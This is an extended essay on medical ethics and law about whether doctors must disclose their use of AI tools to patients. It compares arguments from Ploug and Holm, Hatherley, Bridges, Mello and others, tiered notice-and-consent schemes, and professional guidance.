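The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. A duty to disclose follows, because patients can't refuse a tool they don't know about. Hatherley (2024), who rejects this argument in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, distinguishes two versions of the right. The weak version lets patients refuse a diagnosis or treatment plan that AI produces entirely by itself, while the strong version lets them refuse any that merely involves AI. The man could invoke only the strong version against the first-read tool, since a radiologist also reads his scan. A duty to disclose decision support therefore depends on the strong version.

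Ploug and Holm base the right partly on the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values, and partly on the bias and opacity of AI. Their most unusual argument is that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient might fear that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis, or that AI will take control of important institutions. Such a fear counts as rational only if it rests on a consistent account of how society could end up in an undesirable state, and if that account fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgment of informed people. Evidence that the software is safe wouldn't answer this objection, because the patient could accept that it is more accurate than any doctor and still refuse it, much as someone might boycott a company whose products work perfectly well.

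*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a published reply, accepts the right but rejects this ground for it, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The ground may also exclude people with more personal reasons, such as Cohen's imagined patient, who distrusts AI because his brother died in an accident involving it, not because of a theory about the future of society.

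Ploug and Holm have since also defended a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, though not necessarily from a physician (*The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, 2023). In *AI threat to autonomy* (2024), Holm argues that patients need, at a minimum, the right to know that AI was involved and how, and transparency about the data it used. He adds that they may also need rights to contest its conclusions and to receive "human only" care. Ploug and co-authors have called for rights to request an explanation and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*. They argue that regulating the safety of AI systems is not enough, because patients differ in how they value accuracy and in what role they want AI to have.

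The right to refuse affects when a doctor must tell the patient about AI, as well as what the doctor must say. The man's doctor could make Rodriguez's acknowledgment while giving him the result. But he could use a right to refuse only if someone told him before the software read the scan and a radiologist was ready to read it without the software. Ploug and Holm accept that where this isn't possible, patients might have only a right to demand less AI.

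### Facts that would change a patient's decision

Findley, Woods and colleagues (2020) hold, by Hatherley's account of *Keeping the Patient at the Center of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, that a fact is likely to be material if disclosing it would lead a substantial number of patients to change their decisions about consent. They expect the use of AI to meet this standard because many patients have strong feelings about AI. People also tend to prefer human judgment to an algorithm's even where the algorithm does better, which is known as algorithm aversion.

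Under this argument, a doctor has to disclose only that AI was used. Patients' reasons don't have to be good, so the duty would protect Cohen's grieving brother if enough other patients shared his reluctance. The duty also depends on evidence about patients' behavior, which may vary from case to case. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports 2,675 responses to invented cases whose details varied at random, such as whether the patient had leukemia or sleep apnea. If such details change what people choose, the use of AI could be material for leukemia but not for sleep apnea. The duty could also weaken as patients get used to AI.

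Findley and colleagues expect patients to trust AI too little, while Kiener assumes in one reply that they trust it too much. Both can be right about different patients. Those who trust AI too little mainly need to know that it was involved, but those who trust it too much might find that reassuring and need to hear about the system's limits.

### Values built into a tool

Many ethicists favor shared decision-making, in which the clinician and patient consider the best evidence together and choose according to the patient's preferences. An AI system can interfere with this by favoring some outcomes over others before the conversation begins. Hatherley gives several examples from writers who hold this view. IBM's Watson for Oncology favored treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to preserve its quality. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that aim to control blood sugar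 tightly, which can increase the risk of it falling too low. Diagnostic systems report a disease only above a certain threshold. A high threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and patients may differ over which error they fear more.

If the software that favored surgery for the man with prostate cancer ranked his options by expected survival alone, it gave no weight to incontinence or erectile dysfunction, which he might care about more than a small gain in life expectancy. He wouldn't learn this from being told only that AI contributed to the recommendation. His surgeon would have to tell him what the system was designed to achieve. That is a form of explanation, but a surgeon can give it without knowing how the system weighed his biopsy.

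A related worry is that opaque systems leave doctors unable to answer some questions. A patient might ask why the diagnosis is one disease and not another, and the doctor might only be able to say that the AI indicated it. Disclosure would at least tell the patient why the doctor can't say more, but it would not provide a better answer.

### Silence as a form of deceit

Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, believe that failing to disclose diagnostic AI is unethical because it "may amount to a form of deceit", even though the law may not require disclosure. They are writing about IDx-DR, an autonomous eye-screening system whose output they regard as a diagnosis.

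They assert the point in a sentence without developing it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Physicians normally make diagnoses, so a patient who has heard nothing about software will probably assume that a physician made this one. The clinic knows that the assumption is false and benefits from it, so the patient is deceived even if nobody lies.

The argument is weaker for the CT scan. The man believes, correctly, that a radiologist read it. The doctor's silence would deceive him only if he also believed the radiologist worked unaided, and fewer patients will believe this as more of them learn how hospitals use AI. Correcting a false impression also takes only a sentence or two, but Ursin and colleagues list eight things that patients should hear, including the risk of bias and what happens to their data. Most of their list must therefore rest on other reasons.

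### Bridges on racial bias

*Race in the Machine*, by the law professor Bridges (2024), makes the most demanding proposal. It quotes a 2020 news report that one of Minnesota's largest health systems had used AI to help plan the discharge of tens of thousands of patients, few if any of whom knew. Bridges argues that not telling patients is especially troubling when they are people of color, because medical AI probably reproduces the unequal care they have long received. Adding more Black patients to the training data won't necessarily fix this, because accurate records of worse care can still lead a system to recommend worse care.

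Bridges would therefore have doctors tell all patients, and especially patients of color, that an algorithm informed a recommendation and how racial disparities may have affected its accuracy. Suppose a Black patient hopes for a vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean. An AI tool predicts a bad outcome, so her doctor recommends another cesarean. The doctor would have to tell her that:

- AI influenced the recommendation;
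- Black people have cesareans at higher rates, and many of these operations seem to be unnecessary;
- the tool may well reflect those higher rates.

A doctor who knew how well the training data represented Black patients might mention that too.

In Bridges's other main example, a pregnant Black patient has blurry vision and severe headaches and abdominal pain. These can be signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The AI tool predicts that she doesn't have it, and her doctor sends her home. Bridges would require the doctor to tell her that the prediction may reflect physicians' record of undertreating preeclampsia in Black women. A doctor who told her this would be unlikely to send her home without further tests. Bridges also hopes that having to state the disparities aloud will lead doctors to take more care that their tools work for the patients in front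 of them.

General information can mislead patients even without AI. Bridges notes that 32.9 pregnant people died for every 100,000 live births in the United States in 2021. The rate was 26.2 for white patients and 69.9 for Black patients, so a doctor who quoted the average would understate a Black patient's risk by more than half.

Cohen was also open to disclosure when there was evidence that developers had trained a system on too few Black women. Bridges argues instead that doctors should presume an opaque system is biased unless an expert can explain its results and show that racism has not shaped them. They also disagree about the algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. Cohen saw its hidden bias as a problem for regulators, while Bridges sees it as a reason to warn patients about every tool, because bias can stay hidden for years.

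A recent change in US regulation makes this disagreement matter more in practice. From January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool, including its training data, known risks and performance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the federal health department finalized a rule ending this requirement. Doctors may now find it harder to learn about the kind of gap Cohen would have them disclose. Under Bridges's presumption, missing information would be a reason for more warnings.

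Bridges also has a political aim. Bridges traces modern informed consent to the Nuremberg Trials' condemnation of Nazi medicine, and wants the practice to recover that opposition to racism by prompting patients to demand social change. Even AI that made pregnancy equally safe for everyone would leave segregated housing and polluted neighborhoods in place, and could make governments less willing to fix them. The presumption of bias only partly serves this aim. If an expert showed that a tool was unbiased, the doctor would have no reason to warn a patient about it, yet the social conditions that Bridges wants patients to hear about would be unchanged. One can therefore accept the presumption without accepting that doctors should use a conversation about a cesarean to mobilize patients politically.

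## The view that clinicians have no general duty to disclose

Joshua Hatherley, a bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen, thinks a doctor can ethically use AI to help reach a diagnosis without telling the patient. In a 2024 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Hatherley argued against "the disclosure thesis", the claim that clinicians have an ethical duty to tell patients when they use medical machine learning and deserve blame if they don't. Most ethicists who had written on the subject accepted it. Cohen had argued only that the law rarely requires disclosure, which left open whether clinicians have an ethical duty to disclose.

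### What Hatherley does and doesn't claim

The argument covers only decision support, not surgical robots or other systems that treat patients directly. It is also limited to "locked" systems, which stop learning before they reach patients, and excludes adaptive ones, which keep changing as new data come in. Finally, it concerns minimum standards. In the AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI—Should They Tell You?*, Hatherley agreed that there are many good reasons to tell patients, but denied that a doctor who stays silent has failed the patient.

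A triage tool and a first-read tool analyzed the chest CT of the man with pneumonia before a radiologist signed the report. On Hatherley's view, the man's doctor might do well to mention the software, but the patient has no moral complaint if nobody does.

Hatherley groups the arguments for disclosure into four types, based on risk, patients' rights, materiality and autonomy, and rejects them all. In the interview, Hatherley said these arguments share an "AI exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is so new that medicine must abandon its usual rules. In the thesis *Data over dialogue* (2025), however, Hatherley defends an ethical duty to disclose and finds the case for several narrow legal duties stronger than Cohen did.

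### Fix the tool or stop using it

Kiener wants doctors to warn patients about how AI can go wrong. Hatherley replies that if a tool is too unreliable to use safely, hospitals should give it a smaller role or stop using it until someone has shown that it works. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could reduce it. A hospital can reduce the risk by running a tool silently on its own patients before any clinician acts on the results, auditing it for bias, and continuing to check it after it goes into use.

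Hatherley also thinks Kiener exaggerates the danger of altered scans. The more likely motive for altering one is insurance fraud. Even simple detectors have scored above 98 percent on a standard measure of how well they separate altered images from genuine ones. Ransomware attacks have shut operating theaters and harmed patients, yet nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware. This reply is convincing, although a fraudster who made a benign scan look malignant could still get someone treated for a cancer they don't have.

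Fixing or withdrawing bad tools doesn't address the risk that remains in good ones. *Ten years on*, an article about British consent law since *Montgomery*, points out that a system's data and assumptions may not fit a particular patient, and that doctors cannot remove this risk by being careful. English courts have not yet decided whether doctors must disclose it. The article's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained on data from a single New York hospital. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed bias in the drugs it recommended for their patients. Hatherley conceded in the interview that technical fixes make such errors less likely but don't eliminate them.

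Regulators keep dangerous drugs off the market, and doctors still warn patients about the side effects of approved drugs. Hatherley is right that disclosure can't replace testing. But suppose the hospital knows that its first-read tool misses more tumors in scarred lungs, and the man's lungs are scarred. The tool may still be worth using, and "fix it or withdraw it" doesn't justify his doctor in hiding the weakness from him.

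Hatherley also objects that it is a double standard to warn patients about biased software but not about biased doctors. Kiener had answered that people trust machines too much. Hatherley counters that experts often reject an algorithm's advice in favor of their own judgment, so doctors may be more likely to act on their own prejudices than on the software's biases. The evidence is mixed, since wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammogram study described earlier.

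Ploug and Holm defend the double standard differently, arguing that teamwork, ethics training and the threat of lawsuits keep doctors' biases in check. Hatherley doubts that these checks work well and notes that some of them apply to AI too, since patients can sue developers and a clinician always works alongside decision support. The double-standard objection works against vague warnings, because the man would learn no more from "software can be biased" than from "doctors can be biased". It is much weaker against telling him that a particular tool has been measured as less accurate for patients like him.

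### Refusing AI and refusing managed care

Ploug and Holm argued that patients have a right to refuse AI, partly because they have a right to act on rational concerns about the future. Hatherley thinks this reasoning would give patients far too many rights. People have long had sensible worries about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting the care they pay for. If a rational concern were enough, patients would also have a right to refuse managed care, a claim Hatherley considers false or "at best, purely aspirational".

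The right would also be expensive to honor. As manufacturers build machine learning into X-ray, MRI and heart-tracing machines, a hospital would have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who refuse it, which would take resources from other patients' care. Pruski points out that laboratories analyze blood samples with automated machines, that nobody tells patients this, and that a patient who demanded analysis by hand would seem odd. Pruski also imagines an AI tool that finds blood clots in the leg better than clinicians do unaided, and compares a patient who wanted treatment without it to someone who asked an emergency department for bloodletting. Patients may refuse the tool, but doctors don't have to provide care they consider worse.

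The best reply comes from *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two demands. A patient might demand that the hospital keep their record out of a particular system, or that it provide a team that works without AI, which would take staff, time and money. Temsah and colleagues consider the first demand much stronger, especially when it concerns privacy or a consequential automated decision. Hatherley's point about parallel services applies only to the second. Patients can't make the first demand if they don't know a tool is being used, so Temsah and colleagues want doctors to disclose any material use of a language model.

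The comparison with managed care also leaves out the difference between refusing something and knowing about it. A patient may have no right to refuse an insurer's rules, but would reasonably expect to be told if those rules had excluded a treatment. Hatherley's objection therefore defeats a sweeping right to refuse, and any duty to disclose that depends on that right, but not a narrower duty to disclose tools that a hospital could easily leave out of a patient's care.

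### Textbooks and prejudiced patients

Findley and colleagues thought AI's involvement was material because many patients would change their decisions if they knew about it. Hatherley first responds with Cohen's comparison between AI and the other things that shape a doctor's judgment. The man's radiologist doesn't tell him which textbook taught her to assess spots on the lung, so it is unclear why she should mention software.

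The student article *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* suggests an answer: patients have an interest in who or what judged their case. A textbook contains the same advice for everyone, but the first-read tool gave an opinion on this man's scan, much as a radiologist in another city might. A blood analyzer also processes the patient's own sample, but it reports a measurement, whereas "probably benign" is a judgment. The textbook comparison therefore works well for software that looks up a guideline but poorly for software that gives the first opinion.

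Hatherley's second answer is the example of a homophobic society where many patients would refuse treatment from a gay doctor. If patients' preferences determined what information was material, gay doctors would have to disclose their sexuality, which is plainly unacceptable. The example defeats any test that only counts how many patients would change their minds. But it is persuasive largely because requiring disclosure would wrong the doctor, who has a private life to protect. Telling a patient about software wrongs nobody in that way, so patients' preferences could still help determine whether AI use must be disclosed.

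In a published reply, *Materiality and practicality* (2024), Pruski agrees that disclosure should not be mandatory, at least not upfront, but finds problems with Hatherley's answers on materiality. He adds that in a democracy, the fact that most people want disclosure might be reason enough to require it, even if Hatherley's arguments are sound. Most Americans do want it, according to a survey covered in Mukherjee's *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (2026). Public support is a better argument for passing a law than for blaming doctors who stayed silent before there was one. The argument also needs a limit, because the majority in Hatherley's example of a homophobic society could use it to justify the disclosures they want.

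Hatherley's third answer is the weakest. People often avoid algorithms' advice, but Hatherley wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that they avoid doctors who take such advice. Experiments in which people rated doctors lower for using AI now count against that claim, and even a lack of evidence would not have shown that patients don't care.

Patients differ on whether they want to be told. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a study based on interviews and focus groups, one patient compared the physician to a plumber and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the physician's opinion. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI in decisions about their care than providers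 assume, mainly if a human oversees it. This partly supports Hatherley, because a human oversees the AI in decision support. But it also suggests that patients care how the software and the doctor divide the work, which they can't see for themselves.

Hatherley's last answer is that it is irrational to avoid a better adviser because it is an algorithm, so a "reasonable" patient wouldn't do it. This holds only if the tool is better for the patient in question. Temsah and colleagues note that people from groups missing from a model's development or testing data may have good reason to doubt it. A reasonable-patient standard can take such caution into account.

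### "The AI told me so"

Some ethicists worry that AI introduces its own values into decisions that should reflect the patient's. Hatherley responds that a system only supplies information, and the doctor still discusses the options with the patient. Textbooks contain values too. A textbook that recommends tight control of blood sugar reflects the same value judgment as the insulin software DreaMed Advisor Pro, and doctors don't tell patients which textbooks they rely on.

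Hatherley adds the condition that the doctor must know what values the system contains. That is a lot to ask of a busy doctor, and it is probably harder now that the US health department has ended its rule on what users of predictive tools must be told. If the surgeon treating the man with prostate cancer doesn't know that the software ranked the options by survival alone, she can't correct for it. Telling the patient about the software wouldn't correct for it either, but it might prompt him to ask what the ranking left out.

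Hatherley is more persuasive about opacity. A doctor who tells the patient about an opaque system still can't explain its answer beyond "the AI told me so". The real fault is that the doctor gave the output too large a role, or that the hospital installed the system at all.

This step is correct within its limits, because telling patients that AI was used does not explain how it works. But telling them can still be useful. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan are better placed to ask informed questions or seek a second opinion. The man with the spot on his lung could ask whether anyone had read his CT before seeing the software's answer, and his doctor could find out without knowing how the software works.

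### Disclosure as a shield

Hatherley also suspects that a duty to disclose could harm patients. If something went wrong, a hospital that had used a poorly tested tool could defend itself by citing the patient's signed consent. In the interview, Hatherley compared this kind of consent to accepting terms and conditions without reading them. Disclosure might also make careless use of AI seem acceptable, because a doctor who always mentions the tool appears to have done everything required.

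Kiener had noticed the same shift in responsibility but saw it as a reason to warn patients first. Hatherley would rather not require disclosure, because hospitals could use it as an excuse to shift responsibility.

But silence can protect a hospital more than disclosure does. The prostate patient can't complain about a system he has never heard of, and *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* notes that patients who know about AI can report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. Warning someone about a risk also doesn't normally excuse carelessness. A patient who accepts the risk of infection can still sue a surgeon who operates with dirty instruments. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical issues, calls consent "a process rather than a liability waiver". British clinicians also have legal and professional duties to be open after a patient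 comes to harm, and *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* applies those duties to AI. A form signed beforehand probably couldn't cancel them.

Hatherley gives no example of a hospital using disclosure to protect itself from liability, and said in the interview only that it could happen. That possibility is a good reason to keep anything resembling a waiver out of a notice, but not to withhold the notice altogether.

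Pruski agrees with Hatherley that regulators, not patients, should deal with bad software, since patients rarely have the technical knowledge to question it. Yet Pruski thinks honesty sometimes requires more than the law does. Doctors must answer truthfully if a patient asks about AI, but few patients know to ask. For now, Pruski considers it prudent to tell patients upfront when AI plays a substantial part in their diagnosis or treatment, and expects the reason for doing so to fade as AI becomes commonplace. Hospitals now use AI widely, but few patients report having encountered it, so the reason for telling them still holds.

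### Chatbots, language models and autonomous tools

Hatherley's argument depends heavily on a clinician weighing the software's output. Autonomous systems such as the eye-screening tool IDx-DR have no such clinician, so the comparison with a textbook fails for them. The weak right to refuse, which covers diagnosis entirely by AI, is also relevant to these systems. Hatherley set that right aside without trying to refute it, because decision support always involves a human.

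The argument doesn't cover hospital chatbots either, because the patient deals with the software directly. It also doesn't fully cover AI-drafted portal messages. When the man with pneumonia asks whether he can stop his tablets early, the draft may help his clinician think, but it is also the text he will read.

Language models that advise clinicians are a harder case for Hatherley's argument. It seems to apply if the developer has frozen the model's parameters, since the model is then locked in Hatherley's sense, and a doctor who asks it for possible diagnoses is using decision support. But Temsah and colleagues warn that these models can present false facts, drug information and references with an air of authority. One system may also summarize a record, look up evidence and propose treatments, which makes it hard to tell background help from real participation. A hospital can test a sepsis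 alert silently for a few months because the alert does one thing. Testing a tool that doctors can ask anything is much harder, which weakens Hatherley's claim that hospitals can deal with the risks before patients need to hear about them.

### Suture types and crowded appointments

Many clinicians reach a similar conclusion for practical reasons. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports on three online focus groups held in May and June 2025 with 19 people connected to the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Physicians worried that required disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own administrative work. One expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI tools. Some participants saw no need to mention a risk calculator, because it assists the physician, and the patient never interacts with it.

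A bioinformatician in the group asked whether surgeons should need permission for the type of suture they use, and whether they should change it if the patient objects. The participant also asked whether a doctor on call at night should have to disclose looking something up, when not looking it up might be more dangerous. Pruski similarly argues that surgeons don't seek consent for each instrument, and anesthetists don't list every way they will monitor a patient, because patients trust them to choose suitable tools.

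The suture comparison is a good argument against asking patients' permission, but it has little bearing on whether to tell them, since a surgeon could mention the suture and still choose it. Pruski also allows an exception when the choice of technology changes the risks, as when a procedure could use either ionizing or non-ionizing radiation. An AI tool that is less accurate for a particular patient seems to fall under the same exception.

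One physician pointed out that clinicians can't turn off some AI models. If a patient objects to such a model, the physician may have to refuse care or override the objection. Some participants therefore proposed telling patients about AI without offering an opt-out. Patient advocates and ethicists mostly wanted patients to know, especially when AI contributes to diagnoses, treatment plans or portal messages. This split is weak evidence at best, because the group that discussed ethics had only eight members, including two providers and two patient advocates.

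Disclosure was still disputed in September 2026, when *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covered a debate among Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the chief executive of the company K Health and a cardiologist from the federal health research agency ARPA-H. UC San Diego Health began using AI to draft portal messages in 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, members of its AI committee considered the objections that clinicians already use other documentation shortcuts and that a notice might worry patients. They decided to tell patients anyway, with an automatic line that also names the physician who reviewed and edited the message. *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), the health system's own account, says hundreds of other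 institutions have since adopted the tool without clear guidelines on what to tell patients.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, advises physicians to tell patients about AI when it is involved in their care and to treat its output as only one input to their own judgment, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). Hatherley and Cohen also regard AI as one input among many, but they infer from this that doctors needn't mention it. The college treats algorithmic bias as an ethical risk that physicians are responsible for, whereas Hatherley would leave most of the work of addressing it to hospitals, regulators and developers.

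## The view that disclosure should rise with risk and with the patient's choices

Hatherley's argument against a general duty to disclose is strongest when a clinician checks the tool, and the arguments for disclosure are strongest when nobody does. Several lawyers and ethicists have therefore stopped looking for one rule for all medical AI. They want hospitals to ask patients for consent to some tools, notify them of others and say nothing about the rest. They disagree about which tools belong in each group because they sort them by different criteria.

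### Three ways to sort AI tools

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, ask whether doctors should treat AI like the older decision aids that they seldom mention to patients, and answer that it depends on the tool. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, sets out the two questions a hospital should consider:

- How great is the risk of physical harm? This depends on how risky the tool is, how likely its errors are to reach patients, and how badly an error could hurt someone.
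- Does the patient have a meaningful opportunity to act on the information? A patient might refuse the tool, or might behave differently after learning about it.

According to the summary in *Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary from Stanford Law School, an AI tool requires consent if it scores high on both risk and patient choice, notice if it scores high on only one, and neither if it scores low on both.

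Risk here means the risk that remains after a clinician has reviewed the output. A tool that often makes mistakes can still be low-risk if the clinician will probably catch them. The second question can justify notice even when the risk is small. Mello, Char and Xu would tell patients that AI drafted an email from their doctor, because a patient who knows this may be more likely to question something odd. A daughter who knows that AI wrote the nurses' summary about her mother may check it for errors and alert the incoming nurse.

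*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Stanford Health Policy, 2025) explains that the scheme covers only tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in health care. Such AI may become more common. Mello has since written about a Utah pilot program, announced in January 2026, in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs and physicians check its actions only at first.

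Rose and Shapiro (2024), in *An Ethically Supported Framework for Determining Patient Notification and Informed Consent Practices*, use the same three outcomes but five criteria:

- how independently the tool acts;
- how far it departs from standard practice;
- whether patients deal with it directly;
- how much clinical risk it introduces;
- how much administrative work notice or consent would take.

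Hospital administrators would score each tool and place it in one of three levels, according to Ohio University's *Heritage College of Osteopathic Medicine researcher tackles ethics of AI* (2024). Rose told the journalist Kusterbeck that patients should give formal consent when a tool makes decisions independently of humans. Rose and Shapiro also recommend consent when a tool's suggestion would significantly change the treatment plan. If the patient's care doesn't change, the hospital may not need to tell the patient.

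The fifth criterion is questionable. The other four concern what the tool does to the patient, but paperwork mostly burdens the hospital, which could cite it to avoid mentioning a risky tool. Rose defends the criterion by arguing that lengthy consent procedures can also interfere with good care, and that too much information can confuse patients and make them anxious. Those are reasons to keep the conversation short, but they don't show that a patient should go without it.

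Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues start from the opposite presumption in *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care*. They conclude from interviews with doctors and AI experts and an analysis of Swiss law that doctors have no ethical or legal obligation to mention AI decision support. They make two main exceptions. Patients must be able to consent to or refuse a system that makes decisions rather than supporting a doctor's. Patients may also have a right to know, and to opt out, when the hospital sends their data to an outside AI provider. The second exception comes from data protection law, so it depends on the country and would apply equally to outside software without AI.

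Shaw and colleagues would also require consent when a hospital uses AI in a nonstandard way. More unusually, they think patients should perhaps be told when a hospital is *not* using AI that could give them better care. If AI becomes the accepted standard for some task, going without it becomes a risk, and doctors already have to warn patients about relevant risks.

### Five tools compared

The table below applies the three schemes to five tools. Most entries are inferences from the published criteria, since Mello, Rose, Shaw and their colleagues did not all classify these tools. "Neither" means the hospital does not have to obtain consent or notify patients individually.

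| Tool | Mello, Char and Xu | Rose and Shapiro | Shaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ECG reading that a doctor checks | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Sepsis alert | Notice if staff are likely to overlook what it misses or if patients could usefully act on knowing; consent if both | Notice | Neither, unless data leave the hospital |
| Mammogram read by a radiologist with AI | Notice if errors are likely to get past the radiologist or if the patient can choose an unaided reading; consent if both | Notice; consent if the AI significantly changes standard practice | Neither, unless data leave the hospital |
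| Autonomous retinal screening | Outside the scheme; consent by the same logic | Consent | Consent |
| Patient-facing chatbot | Notice; consent if bad advice could do serious harm | Notice; consent if it makes decisions by itself | Consent |

The schemes agree about the first tool and largely about the last two. An automatic reading of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is familiar, and a doctor can check it against the tracing. Nobody checks the results of autonomous retinal screening this way. The IDx-DR system also needs an internet connection to the company's servers, as Ursin and colleagues note, so it may fall under both of Shaw's exceptions.

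A small change in how a hospital uses a tool can move it to another tier, so the hospital has to grade each use of AI rather than each machine. Shaw and colleagues give the example of AI that examines a normal ECG and predicts that the patient will later develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The doctor has never seen the irregular rhythm in this patient and can't verify the prediction. Acting on it could mean taking blood thinners for life, which raises the risk of bleeding. Shaw and colleagues would require consent. The other two schemes also favor it, because the prediction could change treatment significantly and the patient could decline to act on it.

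The schemes treat the sepsis alert differently. In Mello's slides, a hypothetical tool called VitalSign scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it estimates at least a 25 percent risk of sepsis. Before the hospital adopted it, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. Mr. Park, a patient recovering from surgery, has unusual baseline readings, and VitalSign sends no alert when he becomes septic. He is severely ill by the time his nurse notices, and he dies.

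Mello uses the case to discuss liability, but it also shows a problem with relying on human review. If VitalSign raises a false alarm, the nurse checks the patient and finds him well, but if it misses a case, there is no output for anyone to review. The nurse is therefore a poor safeguard against missed cases, especially if the tool has replaced the screening she used to do. A hospital that assumed she would catch both kinds of error would underestimate the remaining risk.

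Patients usually can't opt out of a sepsis alert, so Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, treat it as a feature of the hospital, like its standards for buying equipment. They contrast it with a mental health chatbot that a patient can choose to use before booking therapy. Consent suits the chatbot because patients can make a free choice that reflects their values. Both tools first need adequate evidence that they are safe, effective and fair, and a patient's agreement can't make up for missing evidence.

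That argument rules out asking Mr. Park's permission, but a notice could still have helped him. If someone had told him and his family that the software can miss infections, they might have called the nurse sooner. That would count as acting on the information under Mello's second question, even though he couldn't refuse the tool. So whether a patient can act on a notice depends partly on its content.

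The schemes give different weight to a radiologist's involvement in mammography. Shaw and colleagues think consent may be unnecessary if doctors can interpret the AI's results and make their own recommendation. Mello, Char and Xu would also ask how often the radiologist catches the AI's mistakes. In the mammogram study described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists, which is a reason to ask this too.

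The schemes also treat privacy differently. Mello, Char and Xu count only physical harm as risk, so a physically harmless billing tool that sends records to an outside company could need neither notice nor consent if patients can't do anything about it. Shaw and colleagues would have the hospital check whether patients have a right to object. Their scheme doesn't clearly cover the AI-drafted email, which a clinician reviews and which may never leave the hospital's systems, but Mello, Char and Xu would tell the patient about it. A hospital would do better to use both tests than to choose one.

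### What professional bodies advise

Professional guidance in the United States mostly supports this middle position but barely defines the tiers. The Federation of State Medical Boards (2024), which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted a report on AI in clinical care. Its main themes include informed consent, data privacy and doctors' accountability. The report recommends practices to the boards, so it does not itself bind doctors.

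The American Medical Association is more specific about when doctors should disclose. Its 2023 principles call for "appropriate disclosure and documentation" when AI directly affects patient care, access to care, medical decisions, communications or the medical record. This seems to cover AI-drafted messages and visit notes as well as diagnosis. In 2024, however, a workgroup within the association objected to a paper that recommended disclosing AI at every step of treatment. The workgroup instead favored telling patients in general terms that the practice uses AI tools and that these carry risks.

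In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and health-system group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to notify patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". Yoo, Ratican and colleagues note in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is voluntary, although the two organizations plan more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification program.

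Cohen and coauthors, in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), call this "a surprisingly hard line". They wonder whether every radiology report would now need a disclaimer. But the phrase "when appropriate" leaves that decision to the hospital. A hospital that followed Shaw could omit the disclaimer, and one that followed Rose and Shapiro might include it. Both could say they had followed the guidance.

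Some doctors would drop the lowest tier. Kenneth Iserson, an emergency physician, told Kusterbeck that patients need to know whenever AI contributes to a clinical decision, including triage. He thinks the general consent form for treatment could usually cover this, as long as clinicians are ready to say more. Koliou and colleagues would still exempt software that only corrects the grammar of text a clinician has approved. But they would require disclosure of any risk estimate for an individual patient, so a hospital would have to tell patients about its sepsis alert.

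### What a disclosure should contain

A hospital that has decided to tell patients about a tool still has to choose what to say. Mello lists six items:

1. the fact that the hospital is using an AI tool;
2. what the tool does;
3. the basics of how it works, including the clinician's role;
4. why the hospital believes it improves care;
5. how the hospital monitors its performance, including for different groups of patients;
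6. any choice the patient has about it.

This list would reassure patients more than it would warn them. They would hear why the hospital likes the tool and that somebody monitors it, but not how often it is wrong, what happens to their data, or whether it works less well for people like them.

The checklist by Ursin and colleagues covers those omissions. They wrote it for retinal screening after a search of two databases in January 2021. None of the articles they found on AI and diabetic eye disease specified what to tell patients, so they compiled eight items from 11 articles on AI diagnosis in general:

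1. the AI reaches its result without a physician's oversight;
2. what data go in and what comes out;
3. how developers trained the system and how it learned from examples;
4. the risk of a cyberattack;
5. the risk of bias;
6. the risk of false positives and false negatives;
7. the right to a second opinion from a trained physician;
8. whether and how anyone will use the patient's data beyond the diagnosis.

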